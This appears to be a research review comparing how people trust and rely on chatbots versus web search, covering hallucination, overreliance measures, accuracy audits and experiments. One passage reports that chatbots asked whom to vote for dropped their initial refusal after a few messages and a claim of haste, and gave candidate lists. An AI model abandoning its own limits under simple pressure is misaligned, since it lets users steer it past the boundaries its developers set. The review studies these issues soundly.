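# Trust and Reliance in Chatbots Compared with Web Search over Repeated Information Seeking

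## How chatbots and search engines differ, and how trust and reliance are measured

For most of the web's history, people looked things up by typing a few words into a search engine and choosing among the pages it listed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, they have also been able to ask a chatbot and get a reply in ordinary sentences. A chatbot of this kind is built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least weekly, and that about one query in four is a request for information.

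Researchers have studied whether people believe a chatbot more readily than a page of links, whether they check less and end up right more often, and whether any of this changes with practice. Most experiments compare chatbot users with search users in a single sitting, while most longer studies follow only chatbot users. Comparing the two tools over time therefore requires combining evidence from both kinds of study.

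### One question, two tools

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave four medical questions to 22 people, including whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. Each person saw a screen split down the middle.

The left half held a traditional search engine, running on Microsoft's Bing. It returned a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract, but did not answer the question itself. Users had to choose which results to open and read, notice any disagreements between pages, and decide which page to believe.

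The right half held a chat box running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The same question there produced a single written answer, with no links or sources. The user could then type a follow-up such as "and for a slipped disc?", which makes sense only in the context of the earlier messages. This works because the program sends the model the entire conversation each time, not just the newest message. The model therefore bases each new reply on the earlier turns (a turn is one message and its reply), including any mistakes in them.

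A chatbot's composed answer saves the user from choosing and comparing pages. It also removes cues the user might have used to judge a claim, such as who published it and whether other pages contradict it. Mayerhofer and colleagues note that people already overestimate their ability to judge what they find online, and worry that losing these cues will make the problem worse.

Few people now use a search engine or a chatbot that is purely one or the other. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 automated queries through Google on 7 and 8 December 2025, with no human participants. An AI summary (Google's "AI Overview") appeared above the links for 51.5% of the queries drawn from real users. Summaries appeared for 17.4% of shopping keywords and 94.6% of complex "explain this to me" questions, so they were most common for the kind of question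 a person might otherwise take to a chatbot.

According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), AI Overviews passes extracts from the ranked search results to a language model. It sometimes runs further related searches, and the model then writes a response from the results, with links to supporting pages. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August that some desktop results now open with a long summary and an "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions, so users can go on to a full conversation.

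Chatbots have become more like search engines by adding web search. Among the products in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), Perplexity's Sonar searches the web before every answer, while one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o determines for each query whether to search. One reply from the same chatbot can therefore draw on pages it just fetched, while another relies only on what the model retained from training.

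The AI summary mostly draws on different pages from the links below it. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of sources by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.18. The overlap between the sources used by the summaries and by Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, at 0.11. This complicates any experiment that compares live products. If chatbot users and search users come away believing different things, the cause may be the format or the different pages their information came from.

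### Why a fluent answer can be false

A search engine can lead someone to a false page, but a language model can also produce a falsehood that no page contains. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such falsehoods to two stages of a model's development.

The initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word. The model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur everywhere, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that the rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It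 should make few errors on the capitals of countries, which appear many times. Readers get no warning of an error, because the sentence giving a wrong birthday is as well formed as one giving the right birthday.

Later training reduces such errors, but most of the tests developers use to choose between models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion and none expressed uncertainty.

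Web search helps a chatbot with facts that are recorded on some page, but it helps less when pages conflict. Yazan and colleagues built their experiment on GPT-4.1 with web search switched on, and they could still get both a correct and an incorrect answer from it to the same question. The hard questions were typically ones where several sources met some of the conditions but none clearly met them all.

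### What researchers measure

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will give correct and useful answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's answers. The two often go together, but not always. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on many kinds of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to use a system they distrust, or may think highly of one merely because it agrees with them.

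Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. They treat the score as a general tendency that people brought with them, but participants filled in the scale after six questions with the experimental chatbot, which may have shifted their scores. Some authors also call reliance "demonstrated trust", so a paper that reports a rise in trust may be describing what people did rather than what they felt.

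The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the tool's. If the researcher also recorded what each person thought beforehand, it is possible to count how often people switched. Neither number depends on whether the tool was right, so the useful step is to split the cases:

- **Overreliance** is adopting a wrong answer.
- **Underreliance** is rejecting a right one.

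Researchers need wrong answers to measure overreliance, and they often plant them. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, each of 199 participants saw a chatbot answer three questions correctly and three incorrectly. This makes errors easy to study, but people may treat a chatbot that is wrong half the time differently from a more reliable one.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more broadly, as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and notes that long, free-form replies complicate the usual methods. A person can accept some of the claims in such a reply and reject others. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that measures based on outcomes cannot distinguish someone who weighed the answer before accepting it from someone who accepted it blindly.

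Verification means checking an answer against another source before accepting it. Earlier studies often measured it by asking people whether they had looked elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged every page they visited, and counted AI sources separately from ordinary websites. A log is better evidence than memory, but the extension recorded which tab was active and could not show whether anyone read or understood the page.

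Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people state their confidence as a percentage, it can be measured by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from mean confidence. A positive result means overconfidence. Trust in a tool can be measured the same way, by comparing how often people think it is right with how often it is. Many studies instead ask for confidence on a seven- or ten-point scale, which rules out the subtraction but still shows whether confidence and accuracy move together. Confidence can rise while accuracy falls. Mayerhofer and colleagues asked 22 participants whether antioxidants help female subfertility, before and after letting them use search, chat or both. The number who were right fell from 14 to 8, while mean confidence rose from 1.36 to 5.00 out of 7. On a question about dental sealants, accuracy and confidence both rose. Because participants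 could use either tool or both, these figures don't isolate the effect of the chatbot.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person answering 100 yes-or-no questions alone would get 60 right, and a chatbot would get 90 right.

If the person always accepts the chatbot's answer, accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the overreliance rate is 100% because the person accepts all ten wrong answers. If mean confidence is 95%, the calibration gap is only 95 − 90 = 5 percentage points overall. On the ten questions the chatbot gets wrong, however, a person who is as confident as usual has a gap of 95 points, because none of their answers are correct.

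Now suppose the person accepts all 90 correct answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Overreliance is 7/10, or 70%. Accuracy is 93%, and if mean confidence stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to 2 points. By accuracy and average calibration, this person looks nearly ideal despite missing most of the tool's errors. This happens more easily with better tools, because they make too few errors to change the averages much.

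Suspicion can eliminate overreliance without improving accuracy. A person who rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 40 of the 90 right ones has an overreliance rate of zero, an underreliance rate of 44%, and an accuracy of 60%, which is no better than if they had worked alone.

Even the 70% depends on which errors are counted and what they are divided by. If the person's own 60 correct answers are spread evenly, they would have been right at first on 6 of the 10 questions the chatbot gets wrong. If they made the same mistakes as the chatbot on the other 4, the two initially disagree on 42 of the 100 questions, which are those 6 and the 36 where only the chatbot is right. The 7 errors the person accepts could then be the 4 they had already made and 3 that replaced a correct first answer. Some researchers count only those 3. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides them by all initial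 disagreements, which here gives 3 out of 42, or about 7%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, divides by all the cases in which people were right at first, which here gives 3 out of 60, or 5%.

| Way of counting overreliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors, out of all the chatbot's errors | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all initial disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 3 / 42 | 7% |
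| Right first answers given up, out of all right first answers (*AI, Take the Wheel*) | 3 / 60 | 5% |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that AI misled people in only 1.7% of cases, but that figure cannot be compared with a rate of agreement with wrong answers from another experiment.

### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeated use" can mean several turns on one question, several questions in one sitting, or use over weeks. Studies tend not to distinguish between these, although each raises different problems.

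A session is all the messages or queries a person sends to meet one need for information. Yazan and colleagues measured session length by counting the messages each participant sent. More messages may mean more scrutiny, but asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is not verification in the sense above. The second reply comes from the same model and builds on the first, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

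When a person asks several questions in one sitting, each answer can change how they treat the next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a way to test this. Participants rate their trust after one problem, and the researchers check whether the rating predicts acceptance of the advice on the next. The researchers expected high trust to increase overreliance and low trust to increase underreliance. What participants learn depends heavily on ground-truth feedback, which means telling them the correct answer after they decide. Without it, they may not notice an error and so learn nothing from it. Even with it, errors may be too rare to learn from. The invented chatbot above is right 90% of the time, so it would make no errors in about 35% of ten-question sessions.

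When people use a tool over several weeks, they choose what to ask and when to stop checking, and usually nobody tells them afterwards whether an answer was right. The product also changes during that time. For example, Schwartz notes that Google announced a new Gemini 4 model for Search in November 2026, a couple of days after it began rolling out an update to its core ranking. If trust rises between the first and eighth weeks of a study, the person may have changed or the tool may have improved, and few experiments can separate the two. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the studies in their review measured reliance one interaction at a time, and they call its development over time under-explored.

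## What people expect of each tool, and how accurate each one is

People have some idea of how much to trust a tool before they use it, and whether that idea is reasonable depends on how often the tool is right. Researchers study expectations through surveys and interviews, and accuracy mostly through audits, in which testers ask the tools a fixed list of questions and grade the answers. Neither kind of study follows the same people over time, and nobody in an audit relies on the answers.

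### Who trusts which tool

*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google, a year before the same researchers' experiment on verification. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 173. All 173 used Google every day. Of these, 113 also used ChatGPT every day, and the other 60 used it weekly or monthly.

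Participants rated their agreement that each tool was trustworthy on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used both tools daily gave ChatGPT an average of 4.30, while people who used only Google daily gave it 3.47. The two groups' averages for Google were 4.17 and 4.00, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). People who used ChatGPT more therefore trusted it more, but they didn't trust Google less. When participants had to pick the tool they trusted more, 58% of those who used both daily chose ChatGPT, and 83% of the Google group chose Google.

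Yazan and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer ChatGPT because it was easier to use, even if it sometimes gave incorrect or misleading information. Daily users of both tools averaged 3.54, between neutral and mild agreement, and the Google group averaged 2.38. That looks like a willingness to give up accuracy for convenience. The researchers also suggest a milder explanation, that these daily users may check the chatbot's facts on Google and so can tolerate some errors. They did not ask whether anyone did this.

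Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether daily use builds trust or whether trusting people become daily users. The researchers measured trust in each tool with a single question, and participants could answer with a similar product in mind, such as Perplexity or Bing, so the ratings don't apply to any particular model. The researchers also excluded the eight people who said they never used ChatGPT, who might have trusted it least. They describe adults aged 30 to 55 as trusting ChatGPT more than younger people do, but their own averages support this only for those aged 30 to 40 (4.26). Those aged 40 to 55 gave the lowest rating of any age group (3.79, against 3.81 for the under-30s).

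Prolific users who have all tried ChatGPT are not typical Americans. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, weighted to represent all US adults. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. About four in ten of all adults used them to search for information, and 13% to get news. *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that a third used them in 2024, though Pew worded the question differently then.

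AI summaries reach more people than chatbots do because nobody has to seek them out. In February, six in ten adults told Pew that they read them, and another one in ten were unsure whether they had. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by late August, 59% said they came across them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Someone who says they trust "Google" may now be thinking of these summaries rather than the links.

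Pew's 2026 questions address trust only indirectly. About three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots hurt their ability to stay informed. Most of those who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That figure can only include errors people noticed or thought they noticed.

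CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies of news readers, one with 20 people and one with 53. In the smaller study, by Northwestern University researchers, all 20 people preferred asking an AI tool to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said they knew the answers were imperfect but accepted this for most of what they were doing because the replies were quick and condensed. People in both studies liked steering the information towards their interests, and disliked the ads and paywalls on publishers' sites. The samples are too small to generalise from, although the two teams worked independently and heard similar views from readers.

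The Northwestern participants also decided what to believe by scanning the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening the links. If they trusted the outlet, they trusted the answer, which some called a "transitive property". This shortcut works only if the chatbot has reported the outlet correctly, and researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had found chatbots misattributing quotes and inventing links.

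### What people still take to a search engine or a publisher

According to CJR, the same news readers used chatbots to get a basic understanding of a topic but went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

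However, people no longer rely only on search to check claims. The newsletter Anchor Change reported a June 2026 poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these voters, 44% said they would use it to summarise news or political topics, and 43% said they would use it to fact-check claims. These intentions probably overstate use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of all adults had asked a chatbot about that year's elections.

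People tend to prefer the chatbot's design. In the survey by Yazan and colleagues, both groups named personalised responses as their main reason for preferring ChatGPT. When asked which parts of Google's design they liked better, 23 participants chose "none". The Google group gave Google more credit for its speed.

### Chatbots, links and AI summaries on foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports one of the few audits of how chatbots handle false claims that also includes ordinary search results. NPR, the US public radio network, ran the audit with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and published it on 30 August.

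NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access, for a total of 180 replies. NPR names the products but not the model versions. It also collected results for the same questions from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and analysed the AI summaries on the first three.

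A reply counted as a debunking only if it opened with a direct, accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, assessed the claim or its sourcing accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

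Replies that met only some of the conditions counted as muddled. Meta AI's answer about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France could mislead readers despite containing a warning. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, where a hurried reader could easily miss it.

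A page of links has no single answer to mark in this way, so NPR compared the tools by a looser standard. An AI reply failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often than search engines.

This rule favors search because a page of ten results passes if even one link is sound, whichever link the user opens. A chatbot that beats search under this rule might therefore beat it by more in practice. But someone using search might not type "why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and plainer keywords could bring up better pages. No participants searched for anything in this audit, so we can't tell from it how well people would have done with either tool.

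AI summaries did poorly on average, but products differed widely. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the falsehood most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many replies marked as failures gave useful context and links. Microsoft said its summaries draw on search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. The failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

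NPR also checked how often the tools cited state-controlled or state-aligned outlets, and found that AI answers largely did so at rates similar to search links. A chatbot can help by commenting on a source, as ChatGPT did when it noted that the figures for a petition in Taiwan appeared to come from Chinese state media. But Claude's replies cited state-aligned sites more often when they failed to debunk a falsehood than when they succeeded. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A chatbot with web access therefore depends on what people have published, as search does.

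An older series from NewsGuard looks much worse for chatbots. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to companies making their chatbots answer more questions instead of declining, and giving them access to the web. The 2026 test used different questions and a different scoring method, so its results do not form a trend with these figures. The older series does show that counting only false replies can favour a tool that often refuses to answer.

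### Google's AI summaries became more accurate and harder to check

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions written by OpenAI, each with one known answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the total as 4,326 searches. The summaries had the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Google has since announced a newer model for Search, so neither figure describes the summaries people see now.

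Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. The second point is fair, because OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which raises the error rate. Google prefers its own corrected subset, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi's reply, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), reports that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That answers the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about unusual questions.

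Oumi then checked whether the pages Google cited supported the claims in the summaries. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 summaries it could assess, 39% had the right answer and every claim fully supported, 52% had the right answer but at least one claim that the cited text did not support, and 9% had the wrong answer.

Only 158 questions allowed a direct comparison of the two models:

| Outcome on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
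|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The number of wrong answers in this test fell by roughly eight, so the larger test gives better evidence of improved accuracy. The change in how many answers were supported is bigger. The 37% and 56% are shares of all the summaries, not of the correct answers, as The Decoder presents them. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

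An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links pointed to, but Google may give its model other text that users never see. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether answers were right and its own unreleased model to judge whether the sources supported them, and people checked a small sample by hand. Oumi also sells tools for building such models and advertises them in the same post. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that about one claim in nine in AI Overviews lacked support, compared with one in three in Oumi's test. The obscure questions in SimpleQA may explain part of that difference.

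Google's summary was sometimes wrong even when Google had found the right page. For a question about which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the summary drew on a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Someone who opened that page could have caught the mistake. Oumi did not test the links on their own, so it is unknown whether people using only the links would have got more answers right overall.

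### Voting rules and the 2026 midterms

Voters in the US midterms of November 2026 needed facts that differ by state and change between elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The testers collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were closer to what people ask than SimpleQA's are. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarised the results on 26 October.

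The accuracy figures come from a smaller October sample, whose size Gardner does not give. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting rules were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

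McQue reported the audit for NPR on 2 November (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said the testers had run part of the study through an API, the connection software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API replies against those on the website and found them comparable. Microsoft did not dispute the figures and said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

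The audit did not test ordinary links, so we can't tell from it whether voters would have done better with them. The obvious place for a search user to take this kind of question is the state's election website. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. In the midterms audit, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

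### Why a test score is not the accuracy a person gets

Error rates for chatbots' answers about elections differ widely between audits. The midterms audit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, published in May, that put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The two audits used different questions, products and rules for what counts as an error, so each figure may be right for its own test.

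The mix of questions alone can change an accuracy score substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 99% of easy questions and 85% of hard ones correctly. It is right 97.6% of the time for someone who asks nine easy questions for every hard one, but 92% of the time for someone whose questions are half hard. Testers tend to pick hard questions because easy ones don't reveal differences between products. Google reasonably calls such questions rare, but they may include the ones where a person has no other way to spot a mistake.

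Two people can also get different answers to the same question. The Decoder notes that Google's summaries can change between identical searches made seconds apart. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT team studying how AI replies differ between voters. The team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about overall accuracy or bias.

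Most audits score only a chatbot's first reply, but its answers can change as a conversation continues. Before the midterms, NPR posed as three voters in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three messages, including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. Follow-up messages can also improve accuracy, according to Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted in NPR's story on propaganda. He advises asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and says the second answer is usually better, though he bases this on experience rather than a measured result.

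A user can read a correct reply and still come away misinformed. In Oumi's test, a summary counted as correct if it answered the question asked, regardless of whether its other claims were true. A user may remember a false claim or skip a caveat near the bottom. When a search engine returns links, what people learn depends even more on how they use them, so a search engine has no single accuracy score. Finding out which tool leaves people better informed requires experiments in which people use both.

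### Why the remaining errors can be harder to catch

An improvement from 85% to 91% correct removes two-fifths of the errors. A user who checks every answer on questions like Oumi's catches a mistake about once in every seven checks with the older model and once in every eleven with the newer one. At 99% correct, it would be once in a hundred. Because checking takes as long as before but finds fewer mistakes, it is reasonable to check less, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes then goes unchecked. The total number of false answers a person accepts can still fall, depending on how much less they check.

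The *New York Times*, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, reports that some technologists consider the summaries reasonably accurate, while others worry that ordinary users may not realise they need to double-check them. The trust ratings cannot settle which group is right about users, because an average of 4.30 out of 5 does not show whether people expect too much of a tool that is right 91% of the time.

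The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. A summary that misreads a good source, as in the Goldsboro case, still links to that source, so readers who judge an answer by the names it cites would miss the error. Opening the links is a better test, but Oumi's figures suggest that it is still a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones. About 33% of all claims in its Gemini 3 sample lacked support, and 29 of those 33 percentage points came from summaries that answered the question correctly. An unsupported claim would therefore come from a wrong answer only about 12% of the time, compared with about 6% for a supported claim.

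## Fact-finding and shopping tasks done with a chatbot or a search engine

Researchers usually compare chatbots and search engines by randomly assigning people to one or the other, giving both groups the same tasks and marking their answers. The main experiments of this kind on fact-finding and shopping each took place in a single sitting, so they show how people treat a tool on one occasion. The tool was often a stripped-down version that participants had never seen before.

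### Three tasks with ChatGPT or Google

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, July 2023) is an early comparison of the two. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so its mistakes are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show how large differences between tasks can disappear in an average.

The researchers built copies of ChatGPT and Google so they could log what people did. The Google copy returned ten ordinary links per page. The final sample was 95 people in the United States, with 48 using the chatbot and 47 using the search engine. The researchers told them to use only that tool and not to answer from memory.

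Participants had to name the first woman in space and give her age at the time, list five websites for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati, and check three statements about the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen. Xu and colleagues marked each task out of 10.

| Task | ChatGPT group | Google group |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Flight-booking websites | 9.81 | 9.74 |
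| Checking three statements | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average | 8.55 | 8.77 |

The difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance, but the differences on the space and fact-checking tasks were unlikely to be. On the space task, everyone in the ChatGPT group got full marks for answering Valentina Tereshkova, aged 26. Google's first result also contained the answer, but the page mentioned several people and some participants copied the wrong name.

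One statement in the fact-checking task said that the conference ran from 7 to 15 December, but it ended on the 18th. The chatbot confirmed the false date when Xu and colleagues asked whether the statement was true, but gave the correct one when they asked when the conference took place. In the ChatGPT group, 70.8% of participants (34 of 48) marked the statement as true, which the researchers call overreliance. Some people using Google may also have missed the error, so the gap between the two groups' scores on the whole task is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

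The two groups scored nearly the same on finding flight websites, but that result depends on how strictly the links are graded. Most of the ChatGPT group's links led to the homepages of booking sites. When Xu and colleagues counted only links that led to flights between the two cities, the ChatGPT group scored 5.00 and the Google group 8.88. With these scores, the overall averages would be about 6.9 for ChatGPT and 8.5 for Google.

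The ChatGPT group was faster on every task. Participants reported taking 11.35 minutes in total with ChatGPT and 18.75 minutes with Google. UX Tigers, a website about user experience, reports a 158% gain in productivity with unchanged answer quality, although quality was unchanged only on average. Its calculation implies about 6 minutes for the three tasks with ChatGPT and 15 with Google. The times participants reported, which include writing down their answers, give a gain of 65%.

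Education made little difference to how well people did with ChatGPT, while people with more education tended to do better with Google. Xu and colleagues call this a levelling effect. ChatGPT helped less educated people on the question about space, but on the fact-checking task the ChatGPT group scored lower than the Google group at every level of education. Fewer than 50 people used each tool, so the groups at each level of education were small.

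In a questionnaire afterwards, the ChatGPT group rated the quality of the information higher (5.90 against 4.62) and found the tool more useful, enjoyable and satisfying. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Similar trust could be reasonable, because the ratings covered all three tasks, including the one on which the chatbot made no errors. Still, the errors on the fact-checking task had not made people noticeably more wary.

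### Choosing a car when the tool is sometimes wrong

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate questions that a model usually gets right from one it often gets wrong. They worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, and ran the experiment in spring 2023 with 90 people in the United States.

Participants imagined that they ran a city delivery business and needed vehicles that could hold many packages but were easy to park. They saw five pairs of SUVs, one pair at a time, and had to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length. Each choice required four measurements (the cargo space and length of both SUVs) and a calculation for each SUV.

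Spatharioti and colleagues gave one group a search tool that returned links from Bing, and the other a tool running on GPT-3.5 that gave a written answer without links. The GPT-3.5 tool did not remember earlier queries, so it was not strictly a chatbot. The researchers left out conversation on purpose, so that any difference between the groups would more likely come from the kind of answer people received.

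The first four pairs were popular cars, and the model was usually right about them. The fifth pair always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task required cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the model tended to give the 4Runner's space with them up, so it picked the wrong car.

| Average for each pair of cars | GPT-3.5 tool | Bing links |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
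| Number of queries | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Complexity of queries, out of 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices on the first four pairs | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct choices on the 4Runner pair | 47% | 93% |

The complexity score counts the cars, measurements and calculations in a query. "Jeep Wrangler length" scores 2, while asking which of two cars has the better ratio of cargo space to length scores 5. People with the GPT-3.5 tool often asked for the whole comparison at once. Those with Bing entered simpler queries, but still needed fewer than four on average because they often found pages that compared the cars. The small difference in accuracy on the first four pairs could be due to chance.

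On the 4Runner pair, the GPT-3.5 tool gave a wrong answer to 27 of the 51 people who used it. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none of them asked again about a particular car or measurement. The other 24 got a correct answer and chose the right car. Overreliance among people who saw the error was therefore 100%, and the 47% accuracy is the share of people who happened to get a correct answer from the tool.

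The answer people got depended heavily on how they asked. Of the 30 people who sent only one query, 23 got the wrong answer, and most of these had pasted in the question from the task. Most of the seven who got the right answer had put the question in their own words. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got correct answers. The chatbot in Xu and colleagues' experiment was similarly inconsistent about the conference dates. Users could not know in advance which wording would work.

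The experiment may exaggerate how readily people accept errors in everyday life. Participants earned a flat $4, with no bonus for correct choices, and the GPT-3.5 tool gave them no links to check. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. However, random assignment should have put equal numbers of careless people in both groups, and the Bing group still got the 4Runner right 93% of the time.

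The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally (p = 0.91), which suggests that the people misled by the model didn't know it. But the group using the GPT-3.5 tool liked the experience much more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the Bing group.

### Highlighting the numbers a model is unsure of

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether people would catch more errors if the tool marked doubtful numbers in colour. This second experiment had no search group. All 120 participants used a similar tool running on GPT-3, an older model for which the researchers could see the probability the model had assigned to each piece of its answer. For "47.2" cubic feet, for example, they looked up the probability of "47".

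One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red and the rest in green, and a third saw only the red highlights. Participants compared three pairs of cars, and only the last pair was likely to produce an error. On that pair, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 58% of the group with both colours and 53% of the group with red only.

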